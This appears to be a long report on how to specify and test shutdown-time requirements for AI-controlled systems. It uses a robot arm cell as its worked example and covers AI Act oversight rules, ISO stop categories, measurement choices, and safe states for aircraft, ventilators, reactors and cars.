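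The US government has nevertheless stopped an AI model, using a law written for other purposes. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to the headline of an Axios report cited by Perez, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. If so, officials set a time limit for a single case, and there was no published rule that developers could have used to prepare for it.

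Developers' own commitments do not fill this gap. OpenAI delayed a model at the government's request that same month, but it did so under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and that the companies coordinate checkpoints as capabilities grow. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. Perez objects that such proposals govern how fast companies develop new systems but do not specify how to stop one that is already running.

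Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

### Whether the law should set a number

The main reason to leave the time limit unspecified is that contexts differ so much. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank on a system that reads CVs and ranks applicants. Someone who notices a fault in the ranking has to stop the system before a recruiter acts on the shortlist, which may be hours or days later, so a half-second limit would waste money. The same limit would be too long for a robot arm that can reach a person's hand in 0.4 seconds.

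Lawmakers could set stopping-time limits for narrow classes of product, such as bin-picking arms below a certain weight. These would work better than broader limits, but two identical arms may still need different limits if workers stand twice as far from one as from the other. Machine-safety standards account for this with formulas that relate stopping time to distance.

A legal maximum can also become a target. If the law allowed 0.5 seconds, a maker that could build a robot arm to stop in 0.2 seconds would have little reason to pay for the better brakes. The Machinery Regulation's "as quickly as possible" avoids this problem, but what is possible depends on how much the maker is willing to spend. A law could set a maximum and also require a faster stop where practicable.

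The main argument against leaving the number open is that it makes enforcement harder. Suppose an inspector finds that the arm takes 0.8 seconds to stop. If the legal limit were half a second, that measurement would be enough to prove a violation. Without a limit, the inspector has to show that 0.8 seconds makes oversight ineffective in that particular cell, which the maker's engineers know better than the inspector does. The dispute may not be resolved until someone is hurt. Punzi and colleagues also complain that the AI Act gives providers limited operational guidance, but they propose a checklist of guiding questions, which prompts the provider to think about oversight without giving an inspector a threshold to enforce.

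Where the law sets no time limit, inspectors may be able to hold a maker to the figure in its own specification, but a maker could specify three seconds and pass every test even if that is too slow to prevent harm. It would be better if the law left the number open but required the maker to state one and show how it follows from the time available before harm. An inspector could then check the reasoning as well as the stopping time. Article 14(4)(e) does not explicitly require this, but the standard on human oversight or the delegated acts for machinery could.

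The time limit may matter less than whether a stop exists and whether anyone uses it. Perez had two language models from different companies independently classify reports of AI harm, following rules fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Among incidents where a stop would have been possible, those involving physical harm mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, while those involving informational, economic or societal harm mostly lacked someone with the authority to stop it. People probably stop AI systems more often than the 80% figure suggests, because a successful early stop often leaves no harm to report.

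Perez's plainest example is an escalator accident that involved no AI. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. People walked past him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The law required a marked stop button, and the people walking past had one beside them. A legal limit on the escalator's shutdown time would have made no difference, because the delay came before anyone gave the stop command.

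## How a time limit differs from a functional requirement

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system. The specification for the robot cell also limits how long the halt may take. "The operator can shut the system down" is a functional requirement because it states what the system must do. A time limit, such as "The system reaches a safe state within 0.5 seconds of a stop command", states how well the system must do it. Engineers call this a quality requirement or a non-functional requirement.

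A tester can check the functional requirement by pressing the button once and watching the arm stop. One press isn't enough to check the time limit, even if the arm stops in 0.3 seconds, because the next stop may take longer if the arm is moving faster or carrying a heavier part. The half-second limit gives a measure and a threshold, but an acceptance criterion must also specify the trial conditions and a rule for judging results that vary between trials.

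Some of the writing on intervenability covers only functional requirements. Herrmann, for instance, wants an interface that gives informative feedback and documents each intervention and its effects, so that people can judge afterwards whether the intervention was appropriate. A single demonstration would show that an interface has these features, but it could have all of them and still respond too slowly to prevent an injury.

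### A published half-second limit

The *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), which the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) wrote for a professional exam, gives example acceptance criteria for each AI quality in ISO/IEC 25059. In one example for intervenability, a robot breaches its safety zone, and the production line must then be "capable of being shut down" within half a second of the start of the shutdown. This limit is a non-binding teaching example, and the syllabus gives no reasoning for the figure. Exam candidates only have to be able to give examples of such criteria.

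The wording has gaps that matter in a real specification. The clock starts when someone or something initiates the shutdown, so any delay between the breach and the command doesn't count. A single half-second stop would show that the line is "capable of" meeting the limit, even if other stops took longer. The limit also covers a whole production line, which may include conveyors that take longer to stop than a single arm.

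ISTQB gives another half-second example under user controllability, in which a supervisor can take control of a drone within half a second when it sends a distress signal. If the clock starts at the signal, few people could reliably notice it, decide and act in time. A time limit can also be a minimum. In ISTQB's other example for intervenability, a power grid system must wait 30 seconds before it carries out a critical action, so that an engineer can veto it.

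arc42's catalogue does contain a shutdown requirement, although not under intervenability. In arc42's *Shutdown to safe state*, the system must detect all severe errors, shut down gracefully, and reach a state that prevents hazardous conditions or data corruption. There is no time limit, so a system that took a minute would pass. arc42's *Quality Requirements Template* tells authors to give a specific, measurable criterion with a numeric threshold, and this example doesn't follow that advice.

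### Methods for making a quality testable

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the main international standard on writing requirements, lists nine characteristics that a single requirement should have, which are summarised in *ImReq* (Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues, 2026). One is that the requirement is verifiable, meaning that someone can confirm that it has been met by inspection, analysis, demonstration or test.

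All four methods have a use in the robot cell. Poretschkin and colleagues expect documentation of the technical options for shutting down the whole application and specific subfunctions, and an assessor can inspect that documentation. A demonstration shows that the button stops the arm. The time limit needs a test with instruments and repeated trials, and may also need analysis, such as calculating the braking time for a load that would be too dangerous to try.

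A requirement can be verifiable in principle and still be too vague for a tester to use. Suzanne and James Robertson's Volere template addresses this by giving each requirement a fit criterion, a measurement that lets a tester decide whether the product satisfies it. If the requirement is that the worker can stop the arm quickly, the half-second limit is a fit criterion. *A Framework for Managing Quality Requirements for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2024) presents a template that draws on Volere. It has separate fields for the measurement and its target, so a team can agree on how to time a stop before deciding how fast it should be. Another field holds the rationale, where the maker of the robot cell could record why it chose half a second.

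Tom Gilb, a systems engineering consultant, defines a quality by a scale and a way of measuring it, and marks several levels on the scale. The cell might have a present level of 0.8 seconds, a worst tolerable level of 0.5 and a goal of 0.3. The goal gives engineers a reason to keep improving the brakes after the arm passes, so a legal maximum is less likely to become the target. Gilb has since extended the approach to AI. The outline of his slides in BCS's *AI Quality* proposes describing AI systems by many qualities and costs at once.

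Len Bass, Paul Clements and Rick Kazman use quality attribute scenarios, which have six parts: a source, a stimulus, an environment, the affected part of the system, a response and a response measure. In the robot cell, a worker (source) presses the button (stimulus) while the arm is at full speed (environment), and the cell (affected part) reaches a safe state (response) within half a second (response measure). To write a scenario, the author has to think about the circumstances, which a bare fit criterion may leave out. The response measure isn't necessarily a time limit, though. For safety, the measures that arc42 takes from Bass and colleagues include the percentage of unsafe states that the system avoids.

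With any of these methods, it is still up to the author to say how many stops may be late.

### Why a mean is the wrong measure for a stop

The time measures in ISO/IEC 25023, the standard with measures for ordinary software, come close to what the robot cell needs. A draft of the next edition, ISO/IEC's *Measurement of product quality* (2026), separates response time, which ends when the system first responds, from turnaround time, which ends when it has completed the task. Shutdown time is a kind of turnaround time because the shutdown isn't complete until the arm stops. If the cell lights a lamp 0.1 seconds after the worker presses the button but the arm moves for another two seconds, the response time is 0.1 seconds and the shutdown time is 2.1 seconds.

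The draft measures both quantities by their mean and by "adequacy", the share of results that meet the requirement. Suppose a factory compares two arms over 100 stops each. The first takes 0.45 seconds every time. The second takes 0.2 seconds in 95 stops and 1.5 seconds in the other five.

| Measure | First arm | Second arm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.45 s | 0.265 s |
| 95th percentile | 0.45 s | 0.2 s |
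| 99th percentile | 0.45 s | 1.5 s |
| Share within 0.5 s | 100% | 95% |
| Longest stop | 0.45 s | 1.5 s |

The second arm has a much better mean stopping time, although it is late in 5 of every 100 stops. In a mean, fast results offset slow ones. That is reasonable for a program that processes orders, because time saved on one order is available for the next. But a worker whose hand is in the way during a 1.5-second stop is not helped by the 95 stops that were faster than necessary.

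ISO/IEC also mentions percentiles as an alternative. The 95th percentile is the time that 95% of the stops do not exceed, and here it does not show the late stops. The share of stops within the limit does, but it does not distinguish a stop of 0.51 seconds from one of five seconds, so a tester should report the longest time as well.

ISO/IEC warns in the draft that a mean response time can be hard to interpret on its own, and suggests comparing results with a requirement. Its example requirement, a maximum of 0.5 seconds, is unrelated to shutdown. By contrast, *The Applicability of ISO/IEC 25023 Measures to the Integration of Agents* (2021), which rates the measures for connecting software agents to industrial automation, gives mean response time a higher rating than response time adequacy. This may be right for routine messages between machines, but for a stop, response time adequacy should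 be rated higher.

The adequacy formula is worth checking before reuse, because the draft's version for response time surely contains a drafting slip. For turnaround time, the draft subtracts from 1 the number of late results divided by the number of results measured, so the second arm scores 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. For response time, it divides by the number of response time *requirements* instead, so one requirement and five late responses would give a score of 1 − 5/1 = −4.

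Turnaround time adequacy is a measure of performance efficiency, not intervenability. ISO/IEC lets users adapt measures or define new ones if they explain how each relates to the quality model, so a tester can apply this one to a stop button.

### The half-second sentence as a full criterion

Seven additions turn the half-second sentence into an acceptance criterion. The figures in them are illustrative, like the half second itself.

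1. **Trigger.** A stop command could come from the button, the light curtain or the vision program. This criterion covers a worker pressing any stop button in the cell, and the light curtain gets a criterion of its own.
2. **End state.** The arm stands still, its motors have no power, the gripper still holds its part, and a lamp shows that the arm has stopped. (The exact start and end of the timing need further definition.)
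3. **Load.** The arm is at full speed and full reach with its heaviest part, and the vision computer is as busy as it gets in normal production.
4. **Faults present.** The limit still applies if the camera feed fails, the vision program freezes or the cell loses its network connection. Testers naturally try out a healthy cell, but workers often press the button because something has gone wrong.
5. **Share of stops.** Every stop has to be on time. A limit of 95% would permit the second arm in the table.
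6. **Confidence.** No test can include every future stop. If 299 stops in a row are on time, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 99% of stops under the same conditions would be, whereas 100 stops in a row support a figure of only about 97%.
7. **Consequence of failure.** One late stop fails the cell. Without this rule, a maker under pressure to deliver could call the late stop a fluke and repeat the test until the cell passed.

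The full wording might then be:

> When a worker presses any stop button in the cell, the arm shall be at a standstill within 0.5 seconds, with no power to its motors, the gripper still holding its part and the lamp showing that the arm has stopped. This applies to every stop, at full speed and full reach, with the heaviest part and the highest normal load on the vision computer. It also applies if the camera feed fails, the vision program freezes or the cell loses its network connection. The tester shall make 299 stops with no fault present and 299 with each of these faults, enough to show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of stops in each condition are on time. If any stop is late, the cell shall stay out of production until the maker removes the cause and the tester repeats the whole test.

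This is too long for a single requirement. Another of the nine characteristics in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 is that a requirement states exactly one capability. The first sentence can stand alone in the specification, with the rest in a linked test description. It follows the "when [trigger], the system shall [response]" pattern from the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, a set of five sentence templates that Inthongsuk and colleagues also describe. The templates have places for the trigger and the response, but not for a confidence level.

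The requirement allows no late stops, but the test can only support the claim that at least 99% of stops are on time. If a late stop could crush a finger, one in a hundred would be far too many, so the maker also needs to analyse the brakes and the stop circuit to show why a late stop is much less likely than that.

### Whether the distinction is artificial

Some researchers doubt that requirements divide neatly into functional and non-functional ones. Martin Glinz argued in *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007) that a requirement's classification can depend on its wording. For example, "only authorised staff can start the arm" sounds like a security quality, but "the arm starts only after a staff member enters a code" is a function that serves the same need. In 2016, Jonas Eckhardt, Andreas Vogelsang and Daniel Méndez Fernández classified 530 supposedly non-functional requirements from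 11 industrial specifications and found that most described the system's behaviour.

The half-second limit supports the view that a time limit can be a functional requirement, because it names an event and the behaviour that must follow. Engineers call a system hard real-time if missing a deadline counts as a failure, and a stop button near a worker's hands belongs in such a system. If a robot arm stops only after it has crushed the worker's hand, then for the worker the stop function has failed completely.

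ISO/IEC's own measures also make the distinction less clear. The draft of ISO/IEC 25023 puts the accuracy of a function under functional suitability and turnaround time under performance efficiency, but it uses the same formula for both. If an object recognition function gets 10 of 100 images wrong, its functional accuracy is 0.9. If 10 of 100 stops are late, the turnaround time adequacy is also 0.9. Habibullah and colleagues, however, class accuracy as non-functional.

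A single demonstration can't prove a functional requirement either, since "The operator can shut the system down" presumably means every time. Testers often accept one demonstration because ordinary software usually does the same thing when it gets the same input. Stopping time, however, varies with friction, temperature, load and whatever else the computer is doing, so one measurement is a poor guide to the next.

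So the objection is largely right about the stop button. But Glinz still proposed sorting requirements by the concern behind them, and he kept limits on timing and speed separate from functions, as performance requirements. This separation is also useful in practice. Suppose monthly tests of the arm give 0.30, 0.36 and 0.43 seconds. A record of passes and failures would show three passes, whereas the times show that the brakes probably need replacing before the stopping time reaches the limit. The limit can also change while the function stays the same. For example, if the factory moves the trays closer to the arm, the worker may need a stop within 0.4 seconds.

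The label "non-functional" matters mainly because of how people treat requirements that carry it. Eckhardt and colleagues point out that teams usually document non-functional requirements separately, in vague terms and without quantitative measures. A stop time limit listed among general usability and maintainability goals could easily be neglected in the same way. It is safer to write the limit into the requirement for the stop function, count a late stop as a failure of that function, and still record every stopping time. ISO/IEC TS 8200, the specification on controllability, likewise covers both functional and non-functional testing.

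### Stop deadlines and accuracy thresholds

ISTQB notes that acceptance criteria for AI often need to be statistical or based on thresholds instead of binary, and gives 95% accuracy for an image recognition system as one example. That criterion and the half-second limit both consist of a measure and a threshold, but the accuracy criterion allows for errors. The buyer accepts in advance that the network will misjudge up to one image in 20, and the stop button exists partly because of those errors. Nobody specifying the stop button has a similar backup in mind for it, so the limit should not allow for late stops.

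Difficult cases are also easier to find for a stop. Engineers know that a heavy part and a high speed make a machine harder to stop, and a tester can try both together. For a neural network, nobody can identify the hardest image in advance, so the tester has to rely on a sample that resembles what the camera will see. Maalej, Pham and Chazette (2023), in *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI*, describe how Google's highly accurate model for detecting diabetic eye disease became less accurate in Thai hospitals, where about a fifth of the images fell short of the quality the developers had assumed. A stop test can go wrong in a similar way if the factory later buys heavier parts, but staff can detect that change by weighing them.

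The numbers in a time limit and a functional requirement also come from different sources. Berry (2021), in *RE for AI*, explains that criteria for an AI usually include the values people achieve on the same task. A network that finds parts as reliably as an experienced worker may be good enough. The stop limit depends on how soon the arm could reach someone, regardless of how quickly a person could halt it by hand.

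Maalej and colleagues object to requirements such as "as accurate as possible", because nobody can test them or hold a supplier to them. When it is too early to agree on exact values, they suggest agreeing on levels. For example, a classifier might need a precision (the share of its positive results that are correct) of 80% to 89.9% in its first release and 90% or more in its second. This approach suits a vision program but does not suit a stop button, because the first release can injure a worker just as the second can.

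Habibullah and colleagues show how easily a precise-looking threshold can become untestable. Their sample requirement for a car's lane detection model is an F-score (a measure combining precision and recall) of 99.99999%. If the target were simply the percentage of images the model got right, a tester would need about 30 million images without an error to support it with 95% confidence. In their example of a time limit, a function must detect objects within 0.001 seconds, but they do not specify the computer it runs on or the number of objects in view.

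### How practitioners specify AI qualities

Some early evidence comes from Teaming.AI, an EU-funded project on cooperation between people and AI in manufacturing. In 2022 its researchers reported 14 interviews with people from its industrial partners and software firms, including four machine operators. Each interviewee divided 100 points among 11 quality characteristics: the eight in the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, plus trustworthiness, explicability and auditability. Trustworthiness, functional suitability and reliability ranked highest. The list did not include safety or intervenability, so interviewees could not give points to a fast stop.

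The researchers then asked what would make the system a success and tried to find a metric for each answer. They classed the data protection officers' criteria as functional requirements and gave them no metric. One of these criteria was the confidentiality of operator and machine data, which ISO/IEC 25010 lists as a quality under security. It could have had a metric, but went without one because it was classed as functional.

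The machine operators' criteria were easier to quantify. The researchers found metrics for seven of the eight, and four of those metrics were time spans, such as the delay between detecting a production failure and notifying the operator. None was a stopping time, and the researchers set no thresholds. The results suggest that people who work beside machines readily think about quality in terms of time, though the sample was small and everyone in it had worked on the project for over a year.

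*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* surveyed 22 practitioners about which properties they test, or should test, in machine-learning models. Accuracy made up about 19% of the 128 answers, but latency, the delay before a model produces its output, made up only about 6%. More than half of the respondents had at most read about quality attributes. The paper also criticises ISO/IEC 25059 for mixing properties of a whole system with properties of a single component. This distinction matters for shutdown time, because the team that trains the vision network can't measure it without the arm, the brakes and the button.

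For *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners and surveyed another 50. The interviewees put efficiency ahead of correctness for real-time applications, but efficiency here means producing outputs with little time, computing power and energy. None of the nine qualities in the study concerns a person's ability to intervene, and the researchers treated safety as part of robustness. The result may not apply to robot makers, because the interviewees worked on tasks such as fraud detection and recommendations, where stopping the system rarely prevents physical injury.

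Even people who know what they want may not write it down in a testable form. Inthongsuk and colleagues cite a survey of 90 requirements engineers in which about 47% were unfamiliar with ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148. None of the ten practitioners in their own study used a formal checklist, standard or tool to review requirements. One likely reason is the effort involved. Two of the five practitioners whom Habibullah and colleagues interviewed found the template useful for documentation, but interviewees also thought it was too much work to fill out for every requirement. For the robot cell, it would make sense to fill out the template for the stop limit and describe the colour of the touchscreen in a line.

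According to *AI Standards for Global Impact*, published by the UN telecommunications agency ITU, procurement departments struggle to write clear quality measures for AI into their requests for quotation. Where metrics exist, they usually describe the model's technical abilities, not the whole system. A factory could therefore receive three offers for a robot cell that all state how often the model finds the part but not how long the cell takes to stop.

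A requirement can also refer to a standard instead of stating a time limit. *UC11_R_17*, from the VALU3S project, requires a robot cell that inspects car bodies to obey the rules on safety-rated stops and on speed and separation in two robot safety standards. In the linked test, a person enters the workspace while the robot is moving, and the robot is expected to obey those standards. This approach saves the requirement's writer from inventing a number, and experts have probably thought harder about the subject than one project team could. But the tester still has to work out from the standards how soon this particular robot must stop.

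## What counts as shut down, and when the clock runs

A time limit for stopping the robot arm needs an agreed start and end point. Shutdown time runs from the stop command to the confirmed safe state. A tester could also start the clock when the danger begins or when the controller receives the signal, and could end it as soon as the motors lose power. Each choice gives a different figure for the same stop, and with a limit of half a second, the choice can determine whether the robot cell passes.

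### One stop, sixteen possible times

Suppose the neural network picks a wrong target and the arm starts to turn towards the worker's hand. The worker notices after 0.4 seconds and presses the button 0.5 seconds later. The signal takes 0.03 seconds to reach the safety controller, a small separate computer that handles stops. The network keeps sending targets until 0.10 seconds after the press, when the software that moves the arm blocks it. The arm comes to rest 0.42 seconds after the press, its motors lose power at 0.48 seconds, and a lamp confirms the stop at 0.52 seconds. These values are invented but plausible for a small arm.

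The table gives the time in seconds for every combination of start and end.

| Clock starts when | Last AI output | Motion ceases | Motor power is off | Lamp confirms safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard begins | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.42 |
| The worker notices it | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| The worker presses the button | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| The controller receives the signal | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

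Seven of the sixteen times meet the half-second limit. The shutdown time is 0.52 seconds, so the cell fails. It would pass if the maker stopped the clock when the power went off, or started it when the controller received the signal.

Starting the clock when the hazard appears gives the intervention time, which matters most to the worker but depends partly on how quickly the worker reacts. If the clock starts when the controller receives the stop signal, the controller can log the time itself, but the log leaves out the delay in the button and the cable. It may also miss the worst failures, because the clock never starts if a badly designed radio link loses the signal altogether.

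For light curtains and similar devices, ISO's 2024 standard on where to place safeguards, *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13855), defines an "overall system response time" that runs from when something actuates the sensor until the machine achieves "the intended risk reduction". ISO notes that this can happen while parts are still moving, for example if an arm has slowed to a harmless speed. The standard also defines a "response time", which ends when the safeguarding device reaches its intended state. A light curtain can reach that state before the arm begins to slow down, so a buyer who confuses the two terms could greatly underestimate how long the arm takes to stop.

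Failing the cell because of a lamp may seem harsh when the arm is already still. A specification could reasonably set one limit for standstill and a longer one for confirmation, as long as nobody reports the standstill time as the shutdown time.

### Adding up the parts

The 0.52 seconds in the example consist of seven parts.

| Part | Time (s) | Running total (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Input device: the button moves and its contacts open | 0.01 | 0.01 |
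| Communication: the signal travels to the safety controller | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Controller cycle: the controller reads its inputs and orders a stop | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Software response: the motion software drops the target and plans the stop | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Actuator and braking: the motors slow the arm to a standstill | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Power removal: the controller checks for standstill and cuts motor power | 0.06 | 0.48 |
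| Confirmation: the lamp lights | 0.04 | 0.52 |

*Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, uses only three parts. It adds the response time of the safety devices, the time the machine takes to stop, and a tolerance for things like measurement error and changes in friction. In the robot cell, the first four parts in the table total 0.10 seconds and braking takes 0.32 seconds. The table includes no tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05 seconds, the arm might not come to rest until 0.47 seconds.

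Braking takes more than 60% of the shutdown time, so running the arm more slowly would help more than using a faster computer. Halving the software response time would save 0.02 seconds. If the arm decelerates at a constant rate, its braking time is proportional to its speed, so running at half speed would save 0.16 seconds and reduce the shutdown time to 0.36 seconds.

The sum should use the longest time each part can take. A controller that reads its inputs every 0.02 seconds may detect the signal immediately or almost 0.02 seconds late, and a few trials could easily miss the late case.

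The neural network does not appear in the table because the stop signal bypasses it. One reason to keep the network out of the stop circuit is that its outputs are hard to foresee. Another is that, according to IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system behaves deterministically, and conventional safety standards recommend very different methods from those used to build AI.

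### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies them to a robot arm:

- A category 0 stop removes the power immediately.
- A category 1 stop brings the arm to rest under control and then removes the power.
- A category 2 stop brings the arm to rest under control and leaves the power on.

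A category 0 stop doesn't need the motion software to work, but the movement is uncontrolled. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a crowded cell, it could hit something it would otherwise have missed. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path but needs working motors and controls. Some makers combine the two. The emergency stop on Techman Robot's arms is category 1, but the arm switches to category 0 for most of the faults it can detect in the stop function.

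"Stopped" therefore means something different in each category. A category 0 stop cuts the power almost at once, while the arm is still moving. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a page of safety terms for the company's motor drives, warns people to stay out of the zone while a machine coasts down. After a category 2 stop, powered motors hold the arm still. If timing ended when the power went off, a category 0 stop would record a very short time even though the arm was still moving, and a category 2 stop would never count as finished.

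The same problem can affect a category 1 stop. ManualsLib's *1.1.3 Protective stop and emergency stop* describes how ABB's IRC5 robot controller uses the motors to bring the robot to rest, then removes their power after about one second. An arm that stopped moving after 0.4 seconds would fail a half-second limit that required the power to be off. The buyer would have to accept a monitored standstill as the end point, allow more time for power removal, or choose another controller.

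Stopping time can depend on the stop category. On an older generation of its arms, Universal Robots (2018) linked two stops to the same emergency button. A category 1 stop orders all the joints to stop and cuts the power once they are still. As a backup, a timer starts a category 0 stop after 0.524 seconds. Universal Robots gives a realistic maximum of about 0.3 seconds for the category 1 stop on its smallest arm and 0.4 seconds on the two larger ones. But if the monitoring of every joint failed at once with the arm at full speed, only the backup would be left, and stopping could take 1.25 seconds.

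An arm of this type with no faults would stop well within the half-second limit. In the worst case, where all the joint monitoring fails at once, the backup would not start until the limit had passed, so better brakes would not help. That failure is very unlikely, and a specification might reasonably exclude it. But the specification should state the exclusion, because otherwise one supplier could quote 0.4 seconds and another 1.25 seconds for the same arm.

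### The principles of an emergency stop

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency stop standard (ISO 13850), permits a category 0 or category 1 stop, chosen according to the risk assessment. The stop must be available at all times and start with a single human action. Like the Fraunhofer catalogue, the standard gives the stop priority over other functions and keeps it active until a reset. It requires dangerous movements to stop "in an appropriate manner", which may involve a particular deceleration rate or a predetermined shutdown sequence, but sets no maximum time.

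One of its principles, which deserves more attention from designers of AI systems, is that the decision to press the button must not require anyone to think about the consequences. If the worker has to wonder whether the arm will drop a heavy part or the line will take an hour to restart, the design fails this principle, however fast the stop is. An AI system's design also fails it if an operator hesitates to halt the system because nobody knows what else depends on it.

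ISO also requires that an emergency stop not disable other protection. The machine must still be able to release a trapped person or put out a fire, and magnetic clamps and brakes may need to keep working. Depending on the risk, an emergency stop can reverse a movement as well as halt it, for example by backing an arm away from a trapped hand.

### Stopping the model, the machine and the hazard

In the first column of the table of sixteen times, the clock stops at the network's last output. That moment is easy to log but is a very weak indicator of safety, because the network only chooses targets and other software moves the arm to them. If someone halts only the vision program, the arm will continue to the last target it received, which may be where the worker's hand is. A heater or conveyor can keep running on its last command for much longer, because its task has no defined end.

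One remedy is to give each command an expiry time. The motion software could require a fresh confirmation every 0.1 seconds and stop the arm if none arrived. This would also protect the worker if the vision program crashed and nobody pressed a button, though braking could start up to 0.1 seconds later.

Stopping the machine may leave the hazard in place too. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* defines the safe state as a stop with drive power removed. That is about as much as an arm's maker can promise without knowing what the customer will attach to it. The table also specifies that an emergency stop cuts power to the tool at the end of the arm. To meet the requirement that the gripper still holds its part after a stop, the company that builds the robot cell could fit a gripper that a spring keeps closed.

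The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) warns that dangerous energy can remain in a robot's capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders, and describes how a leaking hydraulic line can lose pressure and let an arm fall on someone. An arm stopped in a raised position is a hazard of this kind, because gravity can pull it down even when the power is off. The safe state for such a robot has to include a brake that holds the arm up, or a resting position from which it cannot fall.

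A hazard can also move while the machine stands still, as with the rotating laser beam ISO gives as an example in the 2024 standard. In that case, the clock should stop when the beam is off, because timing the movement of the machine's parts would give no useful result.

### Systems that have to keep going

ISO's emergency stop standard excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Many systems that AI might control belong in this group at least part of the time, and their safe state is then some form of continued operation.

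When a handover to a person replaces shutdown, the criterion has to cover whether that person actually gains control. An airliner in flight is the clearest case. Pilots can disconnect an autopilot almost instantly with a button, but the aircraft is only safe if someone then flies it. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and its autopilot, which was conventional software, promptly disconnected. The pilots misunderstood what was happening and stalled the aircraft. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board. If shutdown time had been measured only up to the disconnection, the result would have looked excellent.

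A patient on a ventilator may be unable to breathe alone, so stopping an AI program that adjusts the pressure and oxygen must not stop the ventilator. The machine could return to the last settings a clinician approved and sound an alarm. Leaving an old command in force is right in this case, provided it is not simply the last command from a program that someone has just stopped for working incorrectly.

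Some chemical reactions produce heat and speed up as they get hotter. Cutting power to a plant running such a reaction would also stop the cooling pump and the stirrer, and the temperature could run out of control. Instead, the operators need to close the feed valve and keep the cooling on, possibly for hours. Similarly, when the 2011 earthquake struck, the three running reactors at the Fukushima nuclear plant shut down automatically, but their fuel continued to give off heat. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and the cores melted.

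A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash, so engineers plan a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which the car slows down with its warning lights on and, if it can, leaves the flow of traffic. Under the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, the system first asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it normally waits at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre. The automation has to keep driving for most of that time, so a half-second limit on shutting it down would make the car more dangerous.

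The manoeuvre can also be the wrong choice. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Staying still was the safe state in that situation, but pulling over would have been right in many others. A specification for such a car has to define how the system chooses between them, which is much harder to test than a stopping time.

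The table shows how the robot's criterion might look for each system. The figures are illustrative.

| System | What replaces "a standstill within 0.5 seconds" |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | The autopilot gives up the controls within 0.2 seconds of the pilot's command, without a jolt, and alerts both pilots. In simulator trials, the pilots keep height and speed within stated bounds for the next two minutes. |
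| Ventilator | Within 0.5 seconds the AI program can no longer change any setting. The ventilator returns to the last settings a clinician approved, misses no breath and sounds an alarm until someone responds. |
| Chemical reactor | The feed valve closes within 2 seconds. Cooling and stirring continue, and the temperature stays below its limit throughout, until the contents have cooled to a stated temperature. |
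| Car | The driver's braking or steering overrides the automation within 0.1 seconds. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre after 10 seconds and finishes it within another 30. |

All four criteria still include a short time limit, mostly for taking control away from the AI. The rest of each criterion describes what must stay true afterwards, and for how long. To check this, a tester must record temperatures, breaths or the aircraft's height for the whole period, because a system could meet every deadline and still leave its safe range in between. The length allowed for each period depends on how soon harm would follow, as it does for the robot.

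### Partial shutdown

ISO calls the part of a factory's machinery that a stop button controls that button's span of control. This should normally be the whole machine, but ISO allows a smaller span where stopping all the linked machinery could create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Designers have to consider how much of the machinery is visible from the button and whether someone standing there could recognise a danger. They also have to make it obvious which button stops what.

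In the robot cell, the button should probably stop the conveyor as well as the arm, or parts will pile up at the gripper. The lights and camera can stay on, and the camera's images may help explain what went wrong. If the conveyor takes 1.2 seconds to stop, the shutdown time for that button is at least 1.2 seconds, even though the arm stops after 0.42 seconds. The specification could give the two machines separate limits if the conveyor poses less danger.

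Another kind of partial shutdown switches off only the AI. A technician might turn off the vision program and let the arm repeat a fixed movement between two marked positions. This keeps production going, but it is not a safe state for anyone within reach because the arm is still moving. A report could accurately state that "the AI was shut down in 0.1 seconds" even though the shutdown did nothing to protect the worker.

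### Safe restart

OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The robot was standing still because it had no signal from the sensor to continue. Cleaning the reflector triggered that signal, and the robot resumed its programmed path and struck the worker.

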